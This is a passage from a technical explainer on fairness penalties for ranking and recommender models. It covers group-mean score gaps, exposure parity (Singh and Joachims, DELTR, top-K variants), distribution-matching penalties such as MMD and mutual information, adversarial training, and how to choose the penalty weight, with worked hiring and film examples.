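A model's design determines whether it can add the constant. In a linear model, any feature that describes only the user adds the same number to every item in that user's list, so training can reduce the penalty by changing only those features' weights. Matrix factorisation can add the constant if it includes a constant term for each user. A plain dot product has no such term, so changing a user's average usually means changing the user's vector, which may reorder some items.

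Under a pointwise loss, adding a constant to each group's scores to close the gap reduces accuracy but doesn't reorder any user's list. If half the users are women and the loss is squared error, closing a gap of 0.2 this way adds 0.01 to the mean squared error. The 2013 film recommender could add one constant for men and another for women, and every viewer's films would stay in the same order.

Some developers add a pointwise loss to a ranking loss because they need meaningful scores as well as a good order. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) warns that the softmax loss alone can give scores that are arbitrarily bad as predictions. Unlike softmax, the pointwise loss penalises adding a constant to every score in a list, but that shift still doesn't change the ranking.

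A constant does matter if the system uses the scores for something besides sorting. If the job site emails users about every vacancy that scores above 0.35, Anna gets a second email after the shift, about the manager's job. The constant also matters when the site displays predicted ratings or compares scores across users to decide who sees an advertisement.

*Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) sets the stricter condition that every item's score must be independent of the user's group. Anna's scores differ from Mark's by −0.6, +0.2 and −0.2, and the squares of these differences sum to 0.44. The constant reduces this sum only to 0.32, so 73% of the disparity remains, all of it in the order of the jobs.

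### Groups of items

When a list ranks members of both groups, adding a constant to one group's scores can reorder it. In the hiring example, Ben scores 2, David 1, Aisha 0 and Carla −1, so the men's average is 2 higher than the women's. Raising both women's scores by the same amount leaves the order unchanged until the increase exceeds 1. Aisha then passes David, which corrects the list's one mistake. At an increase of 2, the averages are equal, Aisha ties with Ben, and Carla ties with David.

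This shift changes the difference between a woman's score and a man's, so it changes a pairwise loss. Here the loss falls from 1.99 to 1.25 because each group contains one suitable applicant. The penalty therefore affects item-side groups, but the order of the list changes only when one applicant's score passes another's, and closing half of the gap in this example changes no one's position.

### Equal averages with unequal spread

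Suppose four men score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and four women score 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48. Both groups average 0.5, so the penalty is zero. But a company that interviews the top two will see only men. The women fill places three to six, and the other two men come last.

Differences in the spread of scores affect group shares most at the top of a ranking. Suppose equal numbers of men and women have normally distributed scores with the same average, but the men's standard deviation is 1.2 times the women's. Men then make up 60% of the top tenth of candidates and 76% of the top hundredth.

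The penalty can also create a difference in spread, because noise in small batches compresses the protected group's scores more than other candidates' scores. In the earlier example with batches of 256, the protected group's scores lost 23% of their spread. If both distributions are bell-shaped and started with equal spread, a protected group making up 10% of candidates would then hold only about 1.4% of the places in the top 1%, even with equal averages.

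A model can also equalise the averages by raising the scores of candidates ranked too low for anyone to see. A pairwise loss penalises this only slightly. When a relevant candidate scores 6 points above an irrelevant one, raising the irrelevant one by 3 points adds less than 0.05 to the logistic loss for that pair. A ranker can therefore raise the scores of its lowest-scoring women with little increase in loss and leave the top of the list unchanged.

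Zhu, Wang and Caverlee (2021), in *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning*, measured how much a penalty on average scores brings whole score distributions together. They trained matrix factorisation with a pairwise loss and penalised the squared gap between the average scores of two item groups. The divergence between the groups' score distributions fell by about half for science-fiction and horror films, but only by about a quarter for American and Chinese restaurants and for groceries and tools. Some of the remaining divergence may come from a leftover gap in averages rather than a difference in spread. The researchers used groups of items rather than people because they found no standard public data set with sensitive attributes.

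### Shrinking every score

Multiplying all scores by the same positive number keeps their order. If the number is less than 1, the gap between group averages shrinks in proportion, and the squared penalty shrinks faster. Halving the four applicants' scores leaves the ranking and its NDCG unchanged but cuts the gap from 2 to 1 and the squared deviation from 1 to 0.25. The pairwise loss rises by 7%, from 1.99 to 2.12, because the scores of suitable and unsuitable applicants are now closer together.

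A linear model with a single feature and an intercept can respond to the penalty only in this way. Let $V$ be the variance of its scores without a penalty. If the loss is mean squared error and the overall average stays fixed, shrinking the scores by a factor $c$ adds $(1-c)^2V$ to the loss and leaves a penalty of $\lambda c^2\Delta_p^2$. The best factor is

$$c = \frac{V}{V+\lambda\Delta_p^2}.$$

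If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the protected group's deviation is −0.16 and $\lambda = 1$, then the shrinkage factor $c$ is 0.71. The gap is 29% smaller and the predictions are worse, but every list keeps the same order. Because $c$ stays above zero for any finite $\lambda$, increasing the weight doesn't change the order either. Models with more features usually combine shrinking with changes that do reorder items, and we can't tell from the drop in the gap how much each contributed. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of all scores helps separate the two, because shrinking alone doesn't change that ratio.

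### Gaps that cancel across lists and categories

Item-side penalties usually average scores over many lists. For example, one vacancy might have 90 female and 10 male applicants and another 10 women and 90 men, with women scoring 0.2 lower than men in both. Raising every score in the first list by 0.25 makes the women's overall average equal to the men's without changing the order of either list. This does not change a pairwise or listwise loss, which depends only on the differences between scores within a list. Gradient descent tends to produce this shift because the penalty pushes women's scores up and men's down, which raises the average score in a list of mostly women.

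The reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every subgroup disappears or changes sign when the subgroups are combined. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, show that it also affects ranking positions. In their example, two users each have a list that ranks the relevant blue items above the relevant orange ones. Averaged over both users, however, orange items rank higher, at position 4.3 against 4.7 for blue items. This happens because the recommender places relevant items lower for one of the users, a casual user whose relevant items are more often blue.

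The overall gap provably has two parts. One is a weighted sum of the gaps within each user's list. The other depends on which users each group's items suit, and is large when one group mostly suits users whom the recommender serves badly or who have many relevant items competing for the same places. In 160 simulations, the overall gap differed from the true within-user gap by 4 percentage points on average. In a working recommender, researchers found that one group's relevant items received less exposure than the other's overall, but more when they compared exposure among similar users. They withheld the absolute figures because the data were sensitive.

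Zhu and colleagues make a related point about users whose scores have different scales. In an example with three users and two items, X and Y, from different groups, the first user's scores are 0.5 for X and 0.2 for Y, the second's are 0.8 and 0.5, and the third's are 0.2 and 0.8. Both items receive the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so their averages and full distributions match, but X ranks above Y for two of the three users.

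With user-side groups, gaps in different item categories can cancel out. After the shift, Anna's score is 0.4 lower than Mark's for the manager's job and 0.4 higher for the assistant's. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, October 2026) simulated this kind of pattern on a job platform with 8,000 users, about 40% of them women, and 300 offers divided equally into managerial, administrative and other jobs. Women and men had the same true interests, but the training data omitted some of women's interest in managerial jobs and some of men's interest in administrative ones. The researchers varied the probability of omission from 0 to 75%.

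They trained rankers made of boosted decision trees and measured utility as NDCG over the first 20 places, split by category. The overall gap in utility between women and men stayed near zero at every level of missing data, so limiting that gap had no effect and the procedure kept the most accurate ranker. But the rankers served women increasingly badly on managerial offers and men increasingly badly on administrative ones. At 50% missing data, the researchers also varied the share of women among new users from 10% to 90%. Overall utility didn't change, but utility from managerial and administrative offers shifted by about 20% in opposite directions.

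Limiting the gap in each category removed these disparities. But the procedure could only mix existing rankers, and it had to include random rankings to meet the limits, which lowered utility for both groups.

The same study also used MovieLens-1M, a public collection of film ratings, with 5,018 users and 1,280 films in six genres. The researchers set each genre's target at 90% of the ordinary ranker's utility. This narrowed the gap between women and men in all six genres and changed no genre's utility by more than 10%. Two earlier methods did worse. One raised utility for horror by 51% while widening the gap there, and the other closed the gap for romance by halving women's utility. The gaps in the film data may partly reflect taste, since romance made up 40% of women's relevant films and 28% of men's. In the simulation, tastes were identical, so the gaps came from the biased records.

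Taturyan and colleagues measured utility rather than average scores, and they deliberately made the two biases in their simulation equally strong. The simulation shows that opposite gaps can cancel out completely, but not how often this happens on real platforms.

### What researchers found in trained recommenders

Kamishima and Akaho applied their independence penalty to lists in *Consideration on Recommendation Independence for a Find-Good-Items Task* (in the workshop proceedings published by Ekstrand and Sharma, 2017). Their earlier models predicted ratings, but in a find-good-items task the recommender has to pick a few items that the user will like. They found that the penalty made preference scores independent of the group but did not suit ranked lists. Zhu and colleagues later used this paper's squared gap in average scores as their baseline. They added a term that gives every user's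 scores a similar distribution, so that the penalty would have more effect on who reaches the top.

Many fair recommenders try to remove group information from the representation, the vector of numbers that summarises a user inside the model. Researchers usually check such a model by training a classifier to guess the user's group from that vector. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) asked whether the result of this check also indicates how much the recommendations differ between groups.

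The experiments used four variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress a user's history into a short vector and predict further items from it. One was ordinary, and three were designed to hide gender or age. The data were MovieLens-1M, where women make up 28% of users, and synthetic data sets of about 4,000 users and 4,000 items. One experiment used 50 synthetic data sets at each of 50 levels of overlap between the groups' tastes.

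They measured how well a classifier could identify a user's group from the vectors and from the top 40 recommendations, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. For the recommendations, they used a neural classifier and a simpler rule based on how popular the listed items are with the minority group. They also compared how often each group received each item, and used a version of Kendall's tau to compare the 40 items each group received most often.

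On MovieLens-1M, the AUC for recommendations approached 0.5 while the AUC for vectors was still around 0.6, so the lists contained almost no information about gender and age but the vectors still contained some. Models with the same AUC for vectors also produced lists that differed between groups by different amounts. At a given AUC for vectors, one fair model did better than another on MovieLens-1M but worse on synthetic data with more similar tastes. Removing group information made the lists more alike, but the AUC for vectors was a poor guide to which model did this best.

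Some of the difference may come from weak classifiers. The neural classifier often missed small differences between lists that the simple rule detected, and neither used items beyond the first 40. Vassøy and colleagues did not test a penalty on average scores, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. The errors also differ in direction, since vectors can overstate how much lists differ between groups, whereas equal average scores can hide a large difference.

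Their popularity baseline shows that even full parity of scores doesn't guarantee equal lists if the system filters items afterwards. It gives each item the same score for every user, so scores don't depend on the user's group, but it then leaves out items the user already has. If women have already watched most of the popular romances, the baseline recommends them more often to men. In some of the synthetic data sets, items that one group preferred appeared more often in the other group's lists.

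### Penalties that follow the list more closely

For item-side groups, the simplest fix is to normalise each list before computing the group averages. Subtracting the list's average score removes any constant added to its scores, and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any shrinking. In the example with three users, X's normalised scores are 1, 1 and −1, and Y's are −1, −1 and 1. Their averages are 1/3 and −1/3, so the penalty is no longer zero.

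Zhu and colleagues added a loss term that pulls each user's scores towards a standard normal distribution. It reduced the divergence between users' score distributions by 63% to 69% on their three data sets. They combined it with a penalty on differences between the item groups' whole score distributions. Across six film genres, the relative standard deviation of the chance of reaching the top 15 then fell from 0.41 to 0.09. When they raised the weight of the distribution penalty much further, parity in the top 15 got worse again, probably because the penalty outweighed the normalising term.

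Normalising each user's scores to average zero makes every user group's average zero too. A penalty on the gap between group averages is then always zero, however much the groups' rankings differ. To capture those differences, the penalty has to compare the groups' normalised scores item by item or category by category.

A second fix for item-side groups is to compute the gap inside each list. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) describes a measure based on the difference between one user's average predicted scores for two groups of items. Squaring the gap in each list before averaging over lists stops opposite gaps from cancelling. The drawback is that chance adds more to the squared gap in a short list. In a list with three women and seven men, it adds $0.48\sigma^2$ to the expected squared gap, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores within each group, compared with $0.043\sigma^2$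 in the earlier batch of 256. The variance correction for small batches works here too, but only for lists with at least two people from each group.

The table shows which problems remain for item-side groups under each choice.

| Quantity in the penalty | Constants added to lists | Shrinking | Unequal spread | Gaps that cancel across lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average scores | remains | remains | remains | remains |
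| Gap in average scores, each list normalised | solved | solved | remains | remains |
| Squared gap in each list, averaged over lists | solved | remains | remains | solved |
| Gap in exposure over all lists | solved | solved | solved | remains |

Normalising each list and then squaring its gap fixes every problem except unequal spread. To correct unequal spread, the penalty has to depend on whole score distributions or on positions, and average position isn't enough. In the example with four men and four women, the men hold places 1, 2, 7 and 8 and the women places 3 to 6, so both groups have an average position of 4.5. If attention falls with rank as it does in NDCG, the men's average exposure is 0.57 and the women's 0.42. But positions change only when items swap places, so a penalty on exposure needs a smooth approximation before gradient descent can use it.

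## Penalising exposure or whole score distributions instead of average scores

Two groups can have the same average score while one of them holds all the top places. Researchers have therefore penalised differences in exposure (the attention an item gets from its position in the list) and in the full distribution of each group's scores.

### Equal exposure and randomised rankings

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give position $j$ the value $v_j = 1/\log(1+j)$, the same discount as in NDCG, to represent the share of users who look at that position. A system may show different orders to different users, so an item's exposure is an average over positions:

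$$\text{Exposure}(i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that item $i$ appears at position $j$. Demographic parity then means that the two groups have the same average exposure:

$$\frac{1}{|G_0|}\sum_{i \in G_0} \text{Exposure}(i) = \frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{i \in G_1} \text{Exposure}(i).$$

The paper's main example is a website that ranks six applicants for a software job. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find that person suitable. The three men have relevances of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and the three women 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. Sorting by relevance puts the men first, which gives the women 45% less exposure on average, although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower. (The paper prints slightly lower relevances and a 30% exposure gap, but the values used here are the ones that reproduce its accuracy figures.) Requiring equal exposure makes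 the ranking only slightly less useful to employers. DCG, which is NDCG before normalisation, falls by 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031.

No single order of these six people achieves parity, because whichever group holds first place gets more exposure. Even if its other two members come last, its total exposure is 2.51, against 2.25 for the group in places two to four. The system therefore has to vary the order. One optimal solution alternates men and women down the list, starting with a man for half of the employers and with a woman for the other half.

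DCG and the parity constraint are both linear in $P_{ij}$, so Singh and Joachims can find the best probabilities quickly with a linear program. The probabilities can then be split, by a standard theorem, into a mix of at most $(N-1)^2+1$ ordinary rankings of $N$ items. A site can still show each user the same order every time by using the user's identity to choose the ranking. Parity then holds across users but not within any one list.

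The constraint does not take relevance into account, so it can lower DCG substantially. If the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the optimal mix would be the same and DCG would fall by 21%. Singh and Joachims also ranked 25 news articles from two sources. The constraint moved the first appearance of the less relevant source from position 5 to position 1 or 2. The solution was almost a single fixed order, probably because a longer list offers more ways to balance exposure.

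### How DELTR puts exposure into the training loss

Singh and Joachims re-rank items whose relevance they already have. Training a model for equal exposure requires a smooth substitute for positions. Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, propose a method called DELTR, which uses ListNet's top-one probabilities, where $p_i$ is the softmax probability that item $i$ ranks first. An item's exposure in DELTR is this probability times the constant $v_1$, which is 1 with base-2 logarithms. Let $E_1$ be the average exposure of the $n_1$ protected people on a list and $E_0$ that of the $n_0$ others. DELTR minimises

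$$\ell_{\text{list}} + \gamma \,\max(0,\; E_0 - E_1)^2 ,$$

where $\ell_{\text{list}}$ is ListNet's cross-entropy and $\gamma$ is the penalty weight. In the earlier hiring example, the men's average top-one probability is 0.44 and the women's is 0.06, so the penalty is 0.145. In a list of 200 people, the average top-one probability is only 0.005 and the squared gap is tiny, which is why DELTR's weights run from thousands to tens of millions.

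While the protected group is behind, with a gap $D = E_0 - E_1$, the gradient of the penalty (before multiplying by $\gamma$) for person $k$'s score is

$$\begin{cases} -2D\,p_k\left(\dfrac{1}{n_1} + D\right) & \text{if } k \text{ is protected},\\[2ex] \phantom{-}2D\,p_k\left(\dfrac{1}{n_0} - D\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

DELTR's ranker is linear, so the gradient for its coefficients is the sum of these terms, each multiplied by the person's features.

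DELTR differs from the group-mean penalty mainly in the factor $p_k$, which makes the upward push on protected scores strongest for the people nearest the top instead of equal for everyone. Aisha's gradient is −0.058 and Carla's is −0.021, so the upward push on Aisha's score is 2.7 times as strong. Training is therefore less likely to close the gap by raising people ranked too low to be seen.

The penalty is also one-sided. Once the protected group has at least as much exposure as the others, the penalty and its gradient are both zero, and only the ranking loss affects training. *FAIRSEARCH* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2020) illustrated this with 50 artificial items, each described by its score and group. Raising $\gamma$ narrowed the exposure gap when every protected item scored lower than every other item, but when every protected item scored higher, DELTR behaved like ordinary ListNet.

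Top-one probabilities still depend on scores, so two of the earlier problems are only partly solved. Halving all four applicants' scores cuts the penalty from 0.145 to 0.053 without changing the order. One strong candidate can also equalise the group averages, because the probabilities are concentrated on a few people. If Aisha's score rose from 0 to 2.28, the penalty would fall to zero while Carla stayed last. However, adding the same constant to every score in a list does not change DELTR's penalty.

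### DELTR's five experiments

Zehlike and colleagues tested DELTR at a small and a large penalty weight. They compared it with an ordinary ListNet ranker that used group membership as a feature and with a colour-blind ranker that didn't. They also tested FA\*IR, a re-ranking algorithm that guarantees a minimum share of protected people at every point in the list. Every learned ranker was linear. Most of the paper's results appear as plots, so the table gives only the direction of each change relative to the ordinary ranker.

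| Data | Protected group | Colour-blind ranker | DELTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C experts | women (10.5%) | more accurate, more equal | more accurate and more equal at the large weight |
| Engineering students | women (20%) | slightly less accurate, much more equal | more equal, less accurate at the large weight |
| Engineering students | from public schools (35%) | less accurate, less exposure for the protected group | no change |
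| Law students | women (44%) | marginally less accurate, more equal | more equal, marginally less accurate |
| Law students | Black students (6%) | more accurate, more equal | more equal, less accurate |

The W3C data come from the mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium, and the task is to find experts on 60 topics among the people who wrote the messages. The researchers inferred gender from first names, then biased the training data by placing male experts above female experts, and male non-experts above female non-experts, in each list of 200 people. The ordinary ranker exaggerated this bias, putting all the women at the bottom, including the experts. DELTR with the large weight moved women up and placed more of the true experts in the top ten. Accuracy rose with parity because the penalty countered a bias that was unrelated to expertise. The colour-blind ranker did even better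 because it had no access to gender.

The engineering data cover five yearly classes of about 675 students at one university. The rankers trained on four classes and predicted the order of first-year grades in the fifth, using school grades and admission tests. Accuracy here is measured with Kendall's tau. Women had lower test scores and lower grades on average, so equal exposure conflicted with ranking students by their first-year grades. DELTR with the small penalty weight raised women's exposure and stayed among the most accurate methods. With the large weight, it came close to equal exposure and lost accuracy, though less than re-ranking with FA\*IR did.

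Students from public schools did worse on the admission test but got better university grades than private-school students with the same test scores. The ordinary ranker with school type as a feature corrected for this. It was more accurate than the colour-blind ranker, which lacked that feature, and gave public-school students more exposure than private-school students, so DELTR's penalty stayed at zero. Zehlike and colleagues count this among the cases where relevance and parity rise together, but the improvement came from including school type, not from the penalty.

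The rankers predicted law students' first-year grades from their school grades and scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, using a 10% sample of 21,792 students. Women's results were only slightly lower than men's, but the ordinary ranker gave women much less exposure. DELTR restored much of the lost exposure with a marginal loss of accuracy, and with the large weight it was about as accurate as the colour-blind ranker. In the test by race, the ordinary ranker put every Black student last, even those with strong test scores and grades. DELTR raised their exposure but reduced accuracy, and the colour-blind ranker was the most accurate.

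In three of the four tests where the penalty was active, a colour-blind ranker, which leaves out group membership, was about as accurate as DELTR or more accurate. The case for DELTR is therefore strongest when a developer wants more exposure for a group than a colour-blind ranker gives it, or can't tell in advance whether the group feature will help or harm. Because DELTR's ranker is linear, group membership can only add the same constant to every protected person's score. Much of the penalty's effect could therefore come from changing a single coefficient, whereas a neural ranker could adjust to the penalty in many more ways.

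### Counting only the top of the list

DELTR's group averages include everyone on the list, although a company may interview only the first few. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, September 2025) presents a version that counts exposure only in the first $K$ places. It multiplies each item's top-one probability by a sigmoid of the item's score minus the $(K+1)$th highest score, so the factor is larger for items inside the top $K$ than for those outside it. The penalty is the squared difference between the two groups' averages of these products, and unlike DELTR's, it applies whichever group has the higher average.

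Sorting every list at every training step would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues treat each threshold as the solution of a small minimisation problem and update it a little at each step. They also keep running averages of the group quantities to reduce the error from small batches. In practice they ignore how the sigmoid factor changes with the model, so each step reweights the items near the top without directly rewarding an item for crossing the threshold.

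The experiments used NeuMF, a neural recommender, trained on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. They compared horror films with other films, documentaries with other films, and films released before 1990 with later ones. The table gives results from one of these experiments, in which both penalised versions used the same penalty weight. The exposure gap is the absolute difference between the groups' average top-$K$ exposures.

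| Training | NDCG, top 50 | Exposure gap, top 50 | NDCG, top 200 | Exposure gap, top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.577 | 0.0139 | 0.597 | 0.0034 |
| Full-list exposure penalty | 0.574 | 0.0103 | 0.595 | 0.0012 |
| Top-$K$ exposure penalty | 0.572 | 0.0095 | 0.590 | 0.0012 |

Both penalties narrowed the gap substantially while lowering NDCG by less than 0.01. At this weight, the top-$K$ version has only a small advantage in the top 50 and none in the top 200, where it is less accurate for the same gap. Zhang and colleagues tried many weights and concluded that the top-$K$ version gives the better trade-off overall, especially for short lists, but the figures in the table aren't enough to establish that.

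### Trade-offs that separate scores cannot reach

All these methods still score each item separately and then sort the items by score. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian proved in *Scoring Is Not Enough* (June 2026) that this design rules out some of the best combinations of accuracy and equal exposure.

Suppose that one woman and three men, all equally relevant, apply for a job. With NDCG's base-2 discount, the fairest place for the woman is second, where her exposure is 0.63 and the men's average is 0.64. But a ranker that scores each applicant separately gives three identical men the same score, so the woman comes either before or after all of them. The exposure gap is 0.48 if she is first and 0.28 if she is last. Likewise, in a list of three women and one man, the gap is 0.48 if the man is first and 0.28 if he is last. Because the scores don't depend on who else is on the list, the ranker puts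 the same group first in both cases, which produces the larger gap in one of them.

Adding random noise to the scores doesn't remove the problem. Singh and colleagues show this for any ranker that draws each item's score independently, including the standard Plackett–Luce model for random rankings. Some of the random orders still put one whole group ahead of the other, and reversing the groups would sometimes be fairer.

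This result depends on how they measure unfairness. They multiply exposure by relevance and compute the gap between groups in each displayed list before averaging. Singh and Joachims (2018) average exposure over the random orders first, so opposite gaps cancel and shuffling four equally relevant applicants gives perfect parity.

Scoring each item separately can also lose more utility than necessary when gaps are allowed to cancel across lists. Singh and colleagues constructed an example with items of relevance 1 to 5 that belong alternately to two groups, and drew eight at a time to form a list. The highest possible average utility, measured with a version of DCG, was 13.36. The best fixed scoring with no overall gap reached 11.75, a loss of 12%. Choosing the order list by list also removed the gap but reached 13.21, a loss of about 1%.

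Trying every order is impossible for long lists. Singh and colleagues propose beam search, which builds a ranking from the top down and keeps the few most promising partial lists at each step. On artificial data with known relevances, it came close to the true optimum, while a trained Plackett–Luce ranker did not. Beam search also did better on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, but that comparison is less direct because beam search used relevances from gradient-boosted trees, while the Plackett–Luce ranker was linear. Like other re-ranking methods, beam search needs everyone's group membership when it ranks them.

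Singh and colleagues note that their conclusions don't apply when fairness is a property of the scores themselves. A model that scores items separately can still equalise the groups' average scores or their whole score distributions. The proof also doesn't rule out rankers that take the whole list as input.

### Matching the spread as well as the average

A penalty on score distributions compares the groups' scores directly, without using ranking positions. It aims for distributional parity, which is stricter than mean parity, so the best accuracy achievable under it can never be higher than under mean parity. Practical methods differ in how much of the distribution they compare.

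In *Recommendation Independence*, Kamishima and colleagues added two such terms to a matrix factorisation model that predicts film ratings. Zehlike and colleagues describe them in their survey, *Fairness in Ranking*. If each group's scores follow a normal distribution, with mean $\mu_g$ and variance $V_g$, the Bhattacharyya distance between two groups is

$$B = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{4(V_1+V_0)} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{V_1+V_0}{2\sqrt{V_1V_0}} .$$

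The first part measures the gap in averages relative to the spread of the scores, and the second measures the difference in spread. The other term is the mutual information between score and group. If the scores of everyone together are also treated as normal, with variance $V$, it becomes

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\ln V - \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \pi_g \ln V_g ,$$

where $\pi_g$ is the group's share of the population. Both terms require only averages and variances, so they take little more computation than matching means.

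Both new terms equal 1.21 in the earlier example, where men and women had equal average scores but the four men's scores were widely spread and the four women's were close together. Neither term changes when the model multiplies every score by the same positive number, so training can't reduce them just by shrinking the scores.

The normal approximation is crude, however. With two groups of equal size, the true mutual information can't exceed 0.69, because the most that can be learned from a score is which of the two groups a person belongs to. The value of 1.21 therefore can't be the true mutual information, although it still works as a penalty. More seriously, both terms can be zero when the distributions differ. If four women score 0.4 and one scores 0.9, while three men score 0.3 and three score 0.7, both groups average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Yet a company that interviews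 everyone above 0.6 will interview 20% of the women and 50% of the men.

Detecting such differences requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the distributions. Vassøy and Langseth describe approximating mutual information by sorting predicted ratings into intervals and counting. The counts change in jumps, so they are hard to use in gradient training. *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (2020) instead uses a classifier to estimate the probability of each group given the score. The mutual information is estimated as the average logarithm of the ratio between that probability and the group's overall share, so the quality of the estimate depends on the classifier.

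Vassøy and Langseth also list the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the groups' cumulative score distributions, which equals the largest difference in their pass rates at any cut-off. In the example above it is 0.5, because every woman and half of the men pass at a cut-off between 0.3 and 0.4. It is a useful check after training, even if the model was trained with another penalty.

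### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares distributions through pairs of scores. A kernel function $k$ gives each pair a similarity, commonly

$$k(s,t) = e^{-(s-t)^2/(2h^2)} ,$$

and the squared MMD is the average similarity within each group, added together, minus twice the average similarity between groups:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(s_1,s_1') + \mathbb{E}\,k(s_0,s_0') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(s_1,s_0).$$

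Here $s_1$ and $s_1'$ are two independent draws from the protected group's scores, and $s_0$ and $s_0'$ are two from everyone else's. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. At a width of $h = 0.2$, the squared MMD is about 1.0 in the example with unequal spread and 0.17 in the example where both groups have the same average and standard deviation.

The developer has to choose $h$. If the kernel is very wide relative to the scores, the penalty is almost proportional to the squared gap in averages. Replacing the kernel with the plain product $k(s,t) = st$ makes the penalty exactly the squared gap, so the group-mean penalty is a special case of MMD. If the kernel is very narrow, any two unequal scores count as unrelated, and the penalty gives little indication of which way to move them during training.

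Computing MMD requires comparing every pair of scores in a batch, which is 32,640 pairs for a batch of 256. Each comparison is between two single numbers, so this usually adds little to the computation a neural ranker already needs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size. Small batches also overstate the distance, as they do for group averages. Leaving out each score's comparison with itself removes that bias.

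Some researchers apply these penalties to a model's internal representation instead of its scores. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) contrasts MMD with a mutual-information term for this purpose. That term measures how much the representation depends on the group attribute when all other features stay the same. It can be zero while the representation still reflects group membership through those other features, such as part-time work, so a mutual-information penalty does not necessarily enforce demographic parity.

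*Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) takes a related approach on the user side, splitting each user's vector into a part that contains sensitive information and a part that should be independent of it. It uses the independent part for fair recommendations. This approach is also subject to the earlier finding by Vassøy, Kille and Langseth that group information in users' vectors is a poor guide to how much the groups' lists differ.

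### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds a second model, the adversary, which tries to predict a person's or item's group from the score. Training alternates between improving the adversary's predictions and changing the ranker so that the scores remain accurate but the adversary does worse. Written as a single problem, with the adversary's estimate $a(g \mid s)$ of the probability of group $g$ given score $s$, it is

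$$\min_\theta \; \max_a \;\; \ell_{\text{rank}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ln a(g \mid s)\big] .$$

For a perfect adversary, the expectation equals the mutual information between score and group, minus a constant independent of the ranker. The method then penalises every difference between the groups' score distributions, whatever their shape.

Real adversaries are imperfect, and the simplest kind is no stricter than the group-mean penalty. A logistic regression with the score as its only feature can do no better than guess from the groups' overall shares exactly when the group averages are equal. It would therefore miss the difference between the four men at the top and bottom of the list and the four women in the middle. A neural adversary can learn such a pattern, but may fail to do so in the time available. A developer should check the finished scores with a separate classifier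 trained from scratch, because the ranker may have adapted to the weaknesses of the adversary it was trained against.

Zhu, Wang and Caverlee used an adversary to match the score distributions of item groups, and combined this method with normalised scores for films, restaurants and shop products. The adversarial method can be slow to train. Zhang and colleagues stopped a 2020 version after 4,320 minutes of training on MovieLens, while their implementation of DELTR finished in 84 minutes on the same hardware. They adapted the adversarial method's original code to a much larger data set, so some of the difference may come from the software.

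Even when score distributions match perfectly, users can get different recommendations. After the 0.2 shift in the earlier job-site example, Anna and Mark have the same three scores, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, so every penalty on pooled scores is zero, but the scores are not for the same jobs. An adversary can detect this difference only if it receives the vacancy along with the score, because a 0.8 for the manager's job then indicates a man and a 0.8 for the assistant's job indicates a woman.

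## How the penalty weight is chosen

A penalty on average scores, exposure or score distributions needs a weight, λ, which sets how much extra loss a given reduction in the penalty can offset. With squared error as the loss and λ = 1, a fall of 0.01 in the squared group deviation offsets a rise of up to 0.01 in mean squared error.

That rate depends on the units of both terms. If a developer converts star ratings from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 1, squared error and the squared gap both shrink by a factor of 16, so the old λ still gives the same result. But an absolute gap shrinks only by a factor of 4, so a penalty on it becomes four times as strong relative to the squared error. Pairwise and softmax losses don't grow in proportion to the scores or their squares, so rescaling the scores changes the balance between the loss and either penalty. The protected group's share also matters,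 as the closed-form link between λ and the gap showed. Using the same penalty and linear models, Shi and colleagues tried weights up to 2 for classifying incomes and up to 20 for predicting wages.

### Equal weights and matched scales

The simplest choice is to add the penalty to the loss without weighting either, as Yao and Huang (2017) did in *Beyond Parity*. They trained a matrix factorisation model with squared error, and one of their penalties was the gap between the average ratings it predicted for women and for men. They squared gaps below 1 and took the absolute value of larger ones. Every average gap they report for this penalty is below 1, so in effect they used the squared gap with λ = 1.

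On film ratings from MovieLens-1M, the penalty cut the gap on held-out ratings by 72%, from 0.036 to 0.010. On simulated course ratings from 400 students, it cut the gap by only 31%, from 0.362 to 0.251. Under the closed-form rule, this weight should close at least 80% of any gap on the training ratings. The simulated students mostly rated courses popular with their own gender, so equal averages on those courses probably didn't carry over to the courses they hadn't rated.

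With equal weighting, the penalty weight is 1 and the developer doesn't have to search for a value. But 1 is as arbitrary as any other number, because its effect depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average.

Zehlike and colleagues, who designed the DELTR exposure penalty for linear rankers, started from the ratio between the sizes of the loss and the penalty when choosing the weight. They wanted a large weight that would make the two terms comparable in size and a small weight about ten times lower.

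| Data | Protected group | Share | Small weight | Large weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C experts | women | 10.5% | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Engineering students | women | 20% | 3,000 | 50,000 |
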